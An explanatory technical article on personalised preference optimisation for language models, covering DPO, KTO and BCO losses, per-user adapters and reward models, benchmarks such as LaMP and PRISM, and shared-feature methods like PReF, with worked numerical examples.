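# How differences between users are modelled in personalised preference optimisation

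## How language models are trained on preferences

Personalised preference optimisation trains a language model to favour the responses that one user prefers. It is a branch of preference training, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the answers they liked more probable. Ordinary preference training pools everyone's judgements, so if some users want brief answers and others want long ones, the model ends up serving whichever group supplied more judgements. A personalised method uses one user's choices or writing to adapt the model, or the scoring model that guides its training, to that user.

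A user's data mixes personal traits with traits that almost everybody shares. A journalist's old headlines reflect that journalist's style, but they are also short, grammatical and about the article, as any headline should be. The headlines alone don't show which of these features are personal. Some methods therefore train on data from other people, called auxiliary users, alongside the target user's. The objectives these methods use mostly come from general preference training.

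### Pairs, rewards and DPO

The usual unit of preference data is a pair: two responses to the same prompt, and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each response y to a prompt x a number, its reward r(x, y), and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

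If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50%. It rises to 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

A developer can fit a reward model, a network that outputs r, by maximising the probability it assigns to the recorded choices. If the data do not include who made each choice, the result is a pooled model. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best-fitting pooled reward reproduces the share of annotators who chose each response. If 70 of 100 annotators chose the first response, it predicts that every user has a 70% chance of preferring that response.

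In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next trains the language model to earn high reward without drifting too far from where it started:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's probabilities differ from those of π_ref, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalised.

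Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the known solution of the problem above:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each response and scales it up or down according to the reward. Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. It runs over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

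r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Since Z(x) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when Bradley–Terry subtracts one reward from the other. The remaining term, β log(π/π_ref), is the implicit reward, and it is positive for any response that training has made more probable. Writing r for the implicit reward, y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss for a pair is:

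L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

Suppose a user asks for a recipe and prefers a terse reply to a chatty one. The log-probability of a reply is a sum over its words, so values around −40 are normal. The reference model gives the terse reply −42 and the chatty one −40, while the model partway through training gives them −40 and −43. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2 for the terse reply and 0.1 × (−43 + 40) = −0.3 for the chatty one. The difference of 0.5 corresponds to a 62% probability that the user prefers the terse reply, and the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.47. At the start of training, both rewards were zero and the loss was 0.69.

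Each pair's gradient is weighted in proportion to σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)), here 0.38, so pairs that the model still orders wrongly have more effect on the update. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so rewards of −0.3 and −0.8 would also give a loss of 0.47, even though the terse reply would then be less probable than before training.

### Learning from single texts

DPO needs two responses to one prompt, and a user's records rarely contain them. People send one version of an email and publish one review. *PROPER* (2025), a paper on adapting models to groups of users, describes an author's history in the headline data that many personalisation studies use as a list of articles with their titles, so it includes no titles that the author rejected. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, designed their method, C-BPO, to address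 this gap by using other users' texts as a source of negative examples. Texts by two different users do not form a DPO pair either, because the two people were seldom responding to the same thing.

Two objectives from 2024 work with single texts, each carrying a label such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both compare the implicit reward r of a text with a reference point δ, a threshold that separates high rewards from low ones. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses relative to some starting point. With the weights for the two labels at their default of 1, the KTO loss is:

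thumbs-up: 1 − σ(r − δ)
thumbs-down: 1 − σ(δ − r)

KTO sets the reference point δ from the KL divergence between the model and the reference model. (The original paper leaves β out of the reward and puts it inside σ, so its reference point z₀ equals δ/β.) Sampling enough text to calculate this divergence is slow, so the implementation matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. If training raises the probability of text indiscriminately, δ rises with the reward r and the loss hardly improves, so the model has to learn what distinguishes good responses. Removing the reference point lowered scores on two reasoning benchmarks by 3.6 and 4.0 points.

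KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, and it still beat DPO in a test that kept only one response per prompt and so discarded 72% of the training data. This is good evidence that preference training doesn't need paired responses. It is weaker evidence about training on personal histories, because the negative examples in these experiments came from preference data in which a judge had ranked them below another response, and texts by auxiliary users have not been judged in this way.

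Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, proposed the second objective, BCO, which treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that separates liked from disliked texts:

thumbs-up: −log σ(r − δ)
thumbs-down: −log σ(−(r − δ))

They proved that the two losses for a preferred and a rejected response always add up to more than the pair's DPO loss, so minimising the sum lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Early in training this bound is loose. For the recipe pair, with δ = 0, the sum is 1.15 and the DPO loss is 0.47. The bound tightens as the rewards move apart, and for a given pair it is tightest when δ is midway between the two rewards. BCO therefore sets δ halfway between the average rewards of thumbs-up and thumbs-down texts, and keeps a moving average for stability.

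The effect of δ can be seen in the loss for a single headline. If the target user wrote the headline, its log-probability has risen from −28 under the reference model to −23, and β is again 0.1, then its implicit reward is 0.5. If thumbs-up texts currently average an implicit reward of 0.6 and thumbs-down texts average 0, then δ = 0.3 and the loss is −log σ(0.2) = 0.60. With δ at zero, the loss would be only 0.47, and the headline would seem better learned than it is, since its reward is below the thumbs-up average. If an auxiliary user had written the same headline and the method had labelled it thumbs-down, the loss with δ = 0.3 would be −log σ(−0.2) = 0.80, and training would make the headline less probable.

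KTO and BCO differ in how they treat examples whose reward strongly contradicts their label. When a text with a thumbs-up has a very low reward, BCO's update to raise that reward is nearly at full strength, while KTO's shrinks towards zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this shrinking protects against mislabelled feedback but risks ignoring examples that are hard but correct.

BCO's bound also assumes that the liked and disliked texts answer the same distribution of prompts, which user data can easily break. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well and codes badly, so the thumbs-up set has mostly writing prompts and the thumbs-down set has mostly coding prompts. To correct for this, they give a thumbs-down example more weight when its prompt resembles those in the thumbs-up set. Ma and colleagues state the loss for personalisation without this weight, although a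 beekeeper's emails and a tax lawyer's differ in subject at least as much as those two sets do.

### Fine-tuning on a history and storing the result

The simplest way to train on a user's history is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no negative examples. For each past input x, the developer raises the probability of the text y that the user wrote, word by word, by minimising −log π(y|x). Many personalisation methods begin with this step, and for some it is the only step.

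Keeping a full copy of a large model for every user would be impractical, so most of these methods train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. The usual type is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as a large weight matrix in the model, and adds that product to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 8 (the rank in Ma and colleagues' experiments) has about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many. Any of the losses above can be used to train an adapter, which only determines where the learned changes are stored.

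A model may learn from other users' data before it is trained for a particular person. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) first trains the base model on data from everyone outside its test group, then fits one adapter per user. Ma and colleagues start each personal adapter from one already trained on the task with other people's data.

### Texts that users wrote

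Researchers test these methods on two kinds of data, and a good score means something different on each. The first kind is people's own writing. *LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) has three classification tasks, such as predicting a user's star rating from the text of their review, and four text-generation tasks, such as writing a news headline or paper title in a particular author's style. One task, on email, uses a corpus that is not public, and *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) covers only the other six. A later benchmark, LongLaMP, adds abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts, with outputs roughly ten to thirty times as long as LaMP's headlines and titles. Other studies use public Amazon reviews and hold back some of a user's reviews as targets.

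The average user history in the LaMP tasks ranges from about 16 tweets to more than 180 reviews, depending on the task. But *Democratizing Large Language Models* tested on the 100 users with the longest histories, and the target users in Ma and colleagues' headline task had written 270 headlines on average. Results from these users may not carry over to someone with a dozen emails.

The standard score for generated text is ROUGE, which measures word overlap with what the user wrote. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both usually balance the share of the user's words that the output recovers against the share of the output's words that match. Suppose the user's headline was "Council votes to close harbour bridge". The output "Harbour bridge to close after council vote" scores 0.77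 on ROUGE-1 but only 0.31 on ROUGE-L, because the word order differs. "Council votes to open harbour bridge" scores 0.83 on both, although it means the opposite of the user's headline. ROUGE is still in use, and *Less Is Personal* (September 2026) reports both versions on LaMP.

A high ROUGE score shows that a model can produce text similar to what the user wrote. Much of that similarity may come from the source article, since any competent headline about a harbour bridge would contain "harbour" and "bridge". Writing is also an uncertain guide to preference, because someone who writes long, rambling emails may still want short answers from an assistant. Li and colleagues make this distinction between writing and preference, and judge LaMP not directly applicable to their method, which learns from comparisons.

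### Choices that users made

The second kind of data records people's judgements of responses. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial issue. They rated up to four responses to the opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. Each rating is linked to a pseudonymous profile of the person who gave it. Community Alignment, a later dataset, also links choices between responses to individual annotators.

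The slider scores are noisy, and Kirk and colleagues warn that they are hard to compare across people, because one person's 70 may be another's 85. Converting each participant's scores into preference pairs avoids comparing scores across people, but participants chose their own prompts and so seldom judged the same responses. This makes it hard to tell whether their preferences differ because of taste or subject. The dataset holds about 46 scored responses per person, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, consider it too small to model individual annotators effectively. Participants' survey answers about what they value in a model correlated only weakly with their ratings in conversation, so asking people directly may not make up for the shortage of ratings.

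TL;DR is a dataset of Reddit posts with two summaries each. Its subject is narrow, but several annotators judged the same pairs of summaries, and the data include their identifiers. Dong and colleagues kept only the five most active annotators. On 49% of the pairs, at least one of the five disagreed with the others.

For choices, models are usually scored on prediction accuracy, which is the share of unseen pairs of responses in which the model gives the higher reward to the one the user picked. Guessing gets 50%. This is closer to measuring preference than word overlap is, but it covers only the responses on offer, and ranking them well doesn't show that a language model can write what the user wants. It also doesn't show how much of the accuracy comes from modelling the individual. On TL;DR, the majority's choice agrees with each of the five annotators 81% to 87% of the time. Perfect accuracy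 is unrealistic because people contradict themselves. Dong and colleagues suggest that human consistency probably does not exceed 0.9, based on the reliability of survey answers, because they had no repeated judgements from these annotators. If that is roughly right, knowing the individual could add three to nine percentage points on this dataset to the accuracy of a model that already predicted the majority perfectly.

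## What is lost when each user is trained on alone

Training on one user's data alone avoids the compromises of a pooled model, but one person's history is small and doesn't show which traits are personal and which are shared with other users. Whether isolated training is worth these drawbacks depends partly on how much the compromises worsen the pooled model's fit to each user.

### The cost of one choice for everyone

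Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe the cost with a small game. A player chooses between two responses, A and B, to the same prompt, and scores a point if a randomly drawn user prefers the chosen one. Let z be the probability that a user prefers A to B, which varies from user to user, and let E stand for the average over users. A player who has to choose before seeing the user should pick whichever response has more support on average. A player who sees the user first can pick that user's favourite. Their expected scores are:

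choosing before seeing the user: max(E z, 1 − E z)
choosing after seeing the user: E max(z, 1 − z)

Suppose three users prefer A with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. A player who knows only the average, 0.6, picks A for everyone and scores 0.60. A player who knows each user's probability picks A for the first two and B for the third, and scores (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 = 0.87. If the third user's probability were 0.7, both players would pick A for everyone and score 0.80. The users would still differ in how strongly they favoured A, but knowing this would not change either player's choices.

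The whole gap comes from users who disagree with the common choice, each of whom loses |1 − 2z|. The user at z = 0.1 loses 0.8, while a user at z = 0.45 loses 0.1. Personalisation therefore helps most when a population splits evenly and its members have firm views. Barreto and colleagues describe a subjective question where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer fails 49% of people every time, while mixing the answers in proportion to their support fails everyone about half the time.

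Real responses differ in several ways at once, which makes compromise harder. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and style gets a model that is wrong on all three. If users split 60/40 on each, independently, only 22% would be in the majority on all three. Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps minority users without making anyone else worse off. The game supports this, because no user does worse when the player knows their z. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that user-aware optimisation is never worse than user-agnostic optimisation when preferences differ.

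But the game assumes that the player knows z exactly, and a real system has to estimate it. Suppose the player sees three past choices between A and B from each user and picks whichever option that user chose more often. For the users at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the expected score is 0.83, still far above the 0.60 from ignoring who the user is. For the users at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, it is 0.74, which is worse than the 0.80 from ignoring who the user is. The user at 0.7 will choose their less preferred option in most of the three choices 22% of the time.

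Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a bound on a reward model's error. If all users have the same preferences, distinguishing between them cannot lower the error a model can reach, and in general the model may need more examples to do as well as one that treats all users alike. Their design learns reward features from many people, so a new user only has to supply about 30 answers.

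### One adapter per user

Some methods share nothing between users except the base model. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) groups these methods under the label "no collaboration". They include UserAdapter, which learns a short vector for each person, and PocketLLM, which fine-tunes a model on the user's phone. Privacy is a large part of their appeal, since a user's data can stay under the user's control.

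OPPU ("One PEFT Per User", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning) is the usual baseline for such methods. *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* presents the method, which trains each user's adapter by supervised fine-tuning alone. When a user's history has no inputs, as with a list of old tweets, the adapter learns to predict each next word.

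With Llama-2-7B as the base model, the adapters improved results on all seven LaMP tasks tested, but by very different amounts. Movie-tagging accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, while ROUGE-1 rose from 0.476 to 0.519 for paper titles and from 0.186 to 0.191 for headlines. Putting four relevant items from the user's history into the prompt did better than the adapter on movie tags (62%) and headlines (0.198). Combining adapters with retrieved items or a written profile usually worked best.

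Another test limited the history to the 100 past items least similar to the new request. ROUGE-1 for titles fell to 0.493, still above the 0.476 of the model with no adapter. For tweets it fell from 0.539 to 0.528, almost the same as the 0.527 of the model with no adapter. So some of the benefit on titles remained even when the history was least similar to the request. This could come from learning the author's style or just from additional training on titles, which the model with no adapter didn't have. A comparison with an adapter trained on an equally long history by another author would help to separate these explanations.

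OPPU's loss raises the probability of every word the user wrote, whether or not anyone else would have written it. This effect is limited in practice because the base model has already been trained on the task with other people's data, and fine-tuning changes little where the model already predicts the right word. The push to raise a word's probability is proportional to 0.02 if the model already gives it 98%, and to 0.90 if the model gives it 10%. The adapter therefore learns mostly what the base model did not learn from other users' texts, which is a crude kind of comparison between users. But what it learns includes the user's subjects and chance word choices as well as their style. For example, if a journalist spent a year covering one election, the adapter will learn to favour the word "ballot" as if it were a personal preference.

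There is some evidence that much of what a personal adapter learns is not unique to its owner. *Personalized Pieces* (2024) built an adapter for the target user from pieces of other users' adapters, which it selected using the target user's history. Across six tasks, these adapters performed about as well as OPPU's and needed much less storage and computation.

### Contrasting a user with a model

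One way to make training more specific is to show the model what the user would not have written. Other people's texts are an obvious source, but Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, wanted to avoid the practical and privacy problems of collecting them. Their method, CoPE, makes its own negative examples. It begins with an OPPU adapter and samples three responses from a generic model for each prompt in the user's history. It then gives each response a reward:

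r(y) = log π_user(y|x) − log π_base(y|x)

Here π_user is the personal model and π_base is the generic one, so r is the implicit reward without the factor β. CoPE keeps the response with the lowest r, the one least like the user, and trains the adapter further with DPO, using that response as the rejected one and the user's own text as the preferred one.

CoPE uses the same contrast when it generates text. At each step it chooses the word with the highest value of log π_user − α log π_base, where α sets the strength of the contrast (0.3 for the LaMP tasks and 0.1 for LongLaMP). Suppose that, for the next word of a headline, the personal model gives "series" a probability of 0.50 and "(PHOTOS)" 0.30, while the generic model gives them 0.60 and 0.02. With α = 0.3, the scores are −0.54 and −0.03, so CoPE writes "(PHOTOS)", where the personal model alone would have written "series".

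This rule can also favour nonsense. A word with a probability of 0.04 under the personal model and 0.00001 under the generic one would score about 0.2 and beat both. CoPE therefore ignores any word whose probability under the personal model is less than a tenth of the most probable word's, which here means anything below 0.05.

In one of Bu and colleagues' examples, an author's headline about a photographer ended with the tag "(PHOTOS)". CoPE's headline also ended with the tag, but those from OPPU and the generic model did not. The tag could equally be this author's habit or a convention that all the publication's authors follow, and the comparison does not show which.

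The difficulty is that a user may differ from a model in the same ways that all users do. Imagine another model, π_all, fitted to everybody's texts in the way that π_user was fitted to one person's. The reward then splits into two parts:

log(π_user/π_base) = log(π_user/π_all) + log(π_all/π_base)

The term log(π_user/π_all) measures how a user differs from users as a whole, and log(π_all/π_base) measures how users as a whole differ from the generic model, π_base. Suppose a headline has a log-probability of −28 under π_base, −25 under π_all and −23 under π_user. CoPE gives it a reward of 5, but 3 of those points come from what users have in common. CoPE can't separate the two parts because it never fits π_all.

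The negative examples have the same problem. For the article about the photographer, the generic model wrote a headline about a do-it-yourself photo gallery. Any journalist would have described the article better. If DPO used a headline like that as the rejected response, the model would mostly learn to describe the article.

The size of the common part depends on the generic model. CoPE's experiments use a model trained on the task with other users' data, which should be fairly close to π_all. Bu and colleagues also tried contrasting the personal model with the original Mistral model, which had no task training, and this produced the worst headlines of the options they tested. They suggest that a task-trained model helps to isolate non-personal features and give them less weight. CoPE therefore still needs other users' data to train its generic model, even though it doesn't use their texts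 as negative examples.

Bu and colleagues tested CoPE with Mistral-7B on the 100 users with the longest histories in each of five tasks. The ROUGE-L scores were:

| Task | Generic model trained on the task | OPPU | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
| Reddit posts | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| Headlines | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
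| Paper titles | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

CoPE's average gain over OPPU was 5.7%, with gains of 7% to 10% on the three long tasks and 1% to 2% on headlines and titles. On titles, OPPU was slightly worse than the model with no personal training. On abstracts, each part of CoPE improved OPPU's score of 0.218 on its own. Changing only how the model chose words raised it to 0.232, and adding only the DPO step raised it to 0.230.

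Some of this improvement may not come from personalisation. Earlier work found that contrasting two models also improves ordinary text generation. CoPE also used a strong repetition penalty on the long tasks and none on the short ones. If the baselines ran without it, the penalty may have contributed to the difference between the long and short tasks. On abstracts, CoPE beat OPPU by 43% with the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by only 10% with Mistral-7B. The users were the same, so the larger gain probably reflects the small model's weaknesses more than the users' traits.

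### When a personal reward model stops distinguishing

Separate reward models for each user can fail in ways that an average score doesn't show. In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) had a language model write up to 30 candidates for each prompt, with examples of the user's writing in its context, and used a reward model to pick one. They had no direct record of what users preferred, so they treated a candidate's ROUGE score against the user's text as its true quality. They trained one reward model on all users' data and a separate one for each of the 20 or 30 users in a task.

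On average, the per-user models' scores correlated better with true quality than the pooled model's did, at 0.37 against 0.24 on paper titles and 0.43 against 0.40 on LongLaMP's product reviews. Yet on product reviews the per-user models picked worse candidates. Their correlation was below 0.1 for five of the 20 reviewers (25%), though a breakdown in the paper's appendix implies four. Zhang and He call this collapse. The user's reward model gives almost the same score to every candidate, so picking the highest is little better than picking at random. The pooled model did not collapse for any reviewer.

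Zhang and He blame collapse for the poor choices on reviews, but judging by their figures, it seems to have been a small part of the problem. They estimate the benefit of choosing among candidates from an effective correlation, which is the average correlation between score and quality among candidates for the same prompt, multiplied by the share of users whose models have not collapsed. On reviews it was 0.16 for the per-user models and 0.46 for the pooled one. Leaving out the collapsed users only raises the per-user figure to 0.21. A reward model's scores can correlate well with quality over a user's whole history because the model has learned which prompts tend to get high scores, but this doesn't help it choose between two responses to one prompt.

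| Task | Pooled reward model | Per-user reward models | Per-user models with learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Paper titles | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Abstracts | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Reddit posts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Product reviews | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Neither pooling users nor training on each one alone gave consistently higher effective correlations. The per-user models did better on three tasks and the pooled model on two, and their averages were almost equal, at 0.19 and 0.20. The pooled model was sometimes less stable, collapsing for 33% of users on headlines, compared with 20% for the per-user models.

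Collapse has causes besides a lack of data. On headlines, 33% of users collapsed in the half whose candidates' ROUGE scores varied least, compared with 7% in the other half. If all of a user's candidates score between 0.10 and 0.15, a model that minimises squared error can predict 0.125 every time and be nearly right. Zhang and He also cut the rank of the adapters from 8 to 2, which should reduce overfitting to a small history, but the collapse rate stayed at 20%.

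Their remedy is to make each reward model predict a variance σ² along with its score μ. For a candidate with true quality q, the main part of the loss is:

½ log σ² + (q − μ)²/(2σ²)

The gradient on μ is (μ − q)/σ², so an example with a large predicted variance has less effect on the score. The log term stops the model from predicting a huge variance for every example. With this loss, no user's model collapsed on any of the five tasks, and the average effective correlation rose to 0.61. More data still helped. On headlines, the correlation with ROUGE rose from 0.67 with a tenth of each user's training data to 0.92 with all of it.

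The remedy for collapse uses no data from other users, so collapse is weak evidence that a personal model needs their data. What these models have learned about the person is also unclear, because their target is a ROUGE score, which measures word overlap, and much of that overlap may come from the topic.

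## Sharing one reward model across users with personal weights

In Zhang and He's experiments, separate reward models for each user did no better on average than one pooled model. The commonest way to combine the two is to share almost all of the reward model and give each user only a short list of numbers. The shared part is a network φ that turns a response into K features. The personal part is a vector w_u of K weights, which record how much user u likes or dislikes each feature. The personal reward is the inner product of the two:

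r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y) = w_u,1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_u,K φ_K(x, y)

Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of a choice then depends on the difference between the two responses' features:

P(u prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(w_u · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)])

Suppose there are two features, length and formality. Response A is long and fairly casual, with features (2.0, 0.5), and response B is short and formal, with features (0.5, 1.5). Subtracting B's features from A's gives (1.5, −1.0). Ana likes long answers and cares little about formality, so her weights are (1.0, 0.2). Ben likes short, formal answers, so his weights are (−0.4, 0.8). For Ana, A's reward is higher by 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3, and the model predicts a 79% chance that she prefers A. For Ben, A's reward is lower by 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the chance is 20%. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of choices from both would predict 49% for each of them, which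 is off by about 30 percentage points in both cases.

The average of the two weight vectors is (0.3, 0.5). Ana's weights differ from this average by (0.7, −0.3) and Ben's by (−0.7, 0.3), which are the inter-user differences. The model stores only the totals, so each user's weights combine what most people want with what is particular to that user.

### Learning the features

Three groups proposed this design at about the same time. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) call it PReF and focus on training it reliably and choosing good questions for new users. Barreto and colleagues call it a Reward Feature Model and analyse how many raters it needs. Bose and colleagues call it LoRe, for low-rank reward modelling.

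Training starts from choices labelled with the person who made them, and adjusts the features and all the users' weights together to make those choices probable, so nobody has to name the features in advance. These methods compare users by fitting the same features to everyone's choices. If Ana and Ben disagree about the same pair of responses, the features must capture something about the responses that the two users weight differently.

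The model multiplies features by weights, which makes training unstable. The solution is also not unique, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged. To address this, PReF arranges the choices in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It gets starting values for the weights and features from singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a table by a few underlying patterns. Training refines these values, with a penalty on large weights. Removing either the starting values or the penalty made results vary more between training runs.

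The table is useful only if several users have judged the same pairs. PRISM's participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues added choices by language models simulating users, with preferences from 50 users for each prompt.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the features need to come from data that distinguishes between users. Their raters were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length and its number of adverbs. Keeping a pooled reward model's features and fitting a new final layer for each user did no better than the pooled model. By contrast, a model with features trained using rater identities predicted about 70% of a new user's choices after ten answers from that user. A likely explanation is that length doesn't help a pooled model predict choices if half of the users like long answers and half dislike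 them, so its features may not represent length well enough for a personal layer to use.

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how best to spend a fixed budget of choices. Their bound on the gap between the training loss and the loss on the whole population depends mainly on this quantity:

(V_within/n + V_between)/m

Here m is the number of raters and n is the number of choices from each. V_within measures how much the loss varies between one rater's choices, and V_between measures how much the average loss varies between raters. Suppose V_within is 0.10 and V_between is 0.05. With ten raters and 100 choices each, the result is 0.0051, and with 1,000 choices each, it falls only to 0.0050. With a thousand raters and one choice each, it is 0.00015. More choices from the same raters therefore can't make up for having too few raters. However, a single choice gives little information about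 a rater's own weights, so a real dataset needs several from each rater.

LoRe builds its features on the output of an existing reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights in this family as non-negative shares that add up to one. With such weights, Ben's dislike of long answers would need a separate feature that rewards brevity. PReF and Reward Feature Models allow negative weights, so a single length feature can serve both Ben and Ana.

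The number of features limits how personal the model can become. In PReF's tests on PRISM, with 40 answers from each user, using more than six features brought little further improvement. Barreto and colleagues warn that with too many features, the shared model may in effect become a separate model for each rater, and what it learned would no longer help a new user.

### Fitting a new user from a few answers

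When a new user arrives, the features stay fixed and only the weights have to be found. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and needs little data. For a new user's choices, each written as the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, d, PReF minimises:

−Σ log σ(w · d) + (c/2)‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights, and c sets its strength. Suppose Chloe sees the earlier pair and chooses B, the short and formal response. With c = 1, her estimated weights become (−0.43, 0.28). We can't tell from one choice whether she dislikes length, likes formality, or both.

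PReF picks the next question to reduce this kind of uncertainty. The first answer gave information about responses that are longer but less formal, so the most useful second pair contrasts a response that is both longer and more formal with one that is neither. If Chloe chooses the longer, more formal response, and the difference in features is (1.0, 1.5), her estimated weights become (−0.14, 0.71), and formality now explains most of her behaviour. PReF generates responses with roughly the features it needs, so it doesn't have to wait for a suitable pair. With questions chosen this way, 15 answers gave the same accuracy as more than 40 answers to random questions.

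The calculation at this stage uses only Chloe's own choices, so she benefits from other people only through the features. The penalty also pulls her weights towards zero, which represents indifference between all responses. If the system has no answers from her, it predicts 50% for every pair, even where nearly everyone agrees. Pulling her weights towards the population's average would instead start her with the preferences most users share.

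### How much PReF gained over pooling

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on two datasets. In the first, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for concise or verbose answers. The second was PRISM with the added simulated choices. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF's AUC was 10% to 15% higher than the pooled model's. AUC measures how well a score separates preferred from rejected responses, where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

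A separate reward model for each user did poorly, because each model had to learn from one user's few answers both what makes a response good in general and what that user wanted. This approach needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to perform as well.

The gain carried over to generated text. On PRISM, a language model judge preferred PReF's responses to unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from the user and 80.2% after ten. Responses that followed the participants' own written instructions won 61.9% of the time. The comparison may have favoured PReF, though, because it was trained on simulated choices and evaluated by a simulated judge, while the instructions came from real people.

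In a smaller study with real people, 28 volunteers each compared two responses to 30 prompts. PReF used the first 15 choices to learn the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between a personalised response and GPT-4o's default one. Volunteers chose the personalised response 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This result doesn't show that they preferred those responses because of their own weights. If most volunteers wanted, for example, shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, one set of weights for everyone could have won as often. Comparing each response with one produced from another volunteer's weights would have tested whether the individual weights mattered.

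### Estimating a user with an encoder

Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL) in 2024. It estimates a user's tastes with an encoder network instead of fitting weights. The encoder reads the user's past choices and outputs a probability distribution over a latent vector z that represents those tastes. The reward model takes z as an additional input, so z can affect scores in more complicated ways than a weighted sum allows. During training, the system samples z from the distribution and learns to predict the user's choices with it, while a penalty keeps the distribution close to a shared prior.

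The encoder learns how choices relate to tastes from all users' data, but it estimates each person's z from that person's choices alone. When each user has supplied few choices, the penalty can outweigh the improvement in prediction from using z. The encoder then gives nearly the same distribution to everyone, a failure called posterior collapse, and the reward model behaves like a pooled one.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared VPL with PReF on their simulated users. They included PAL, a method that scores a response by its distance from a point representing the user. (Their text calls the scores AUC, while the caption of their table calls them win rates.)

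| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL matched PReF with five answers but stopped improving after ten. Barreto and colleagues found that VPL predicted new choices by users from the training data about as well as their own model did (61.5% against 61.6%).

### Passing information between users on a graph

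*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compares users more directly. It uses collaborative filtering, a technique from recommendation systems that assumes people who agreed in the past will agree again. It builds a graph whose nodes are users and responses, with positive links between each user and the responses they chose and negative links to those they rejected.

Each node starts with a random vector. Each round of message passing updates users' vectors using those of the responses they judged, and responses' vectors using those of the users who judged them, with separate learned transformations for positive and negative links. The inner product of a user's vector and a response's vector predicts how much the user likes the response, and the system is trained to predict the recorded choices.

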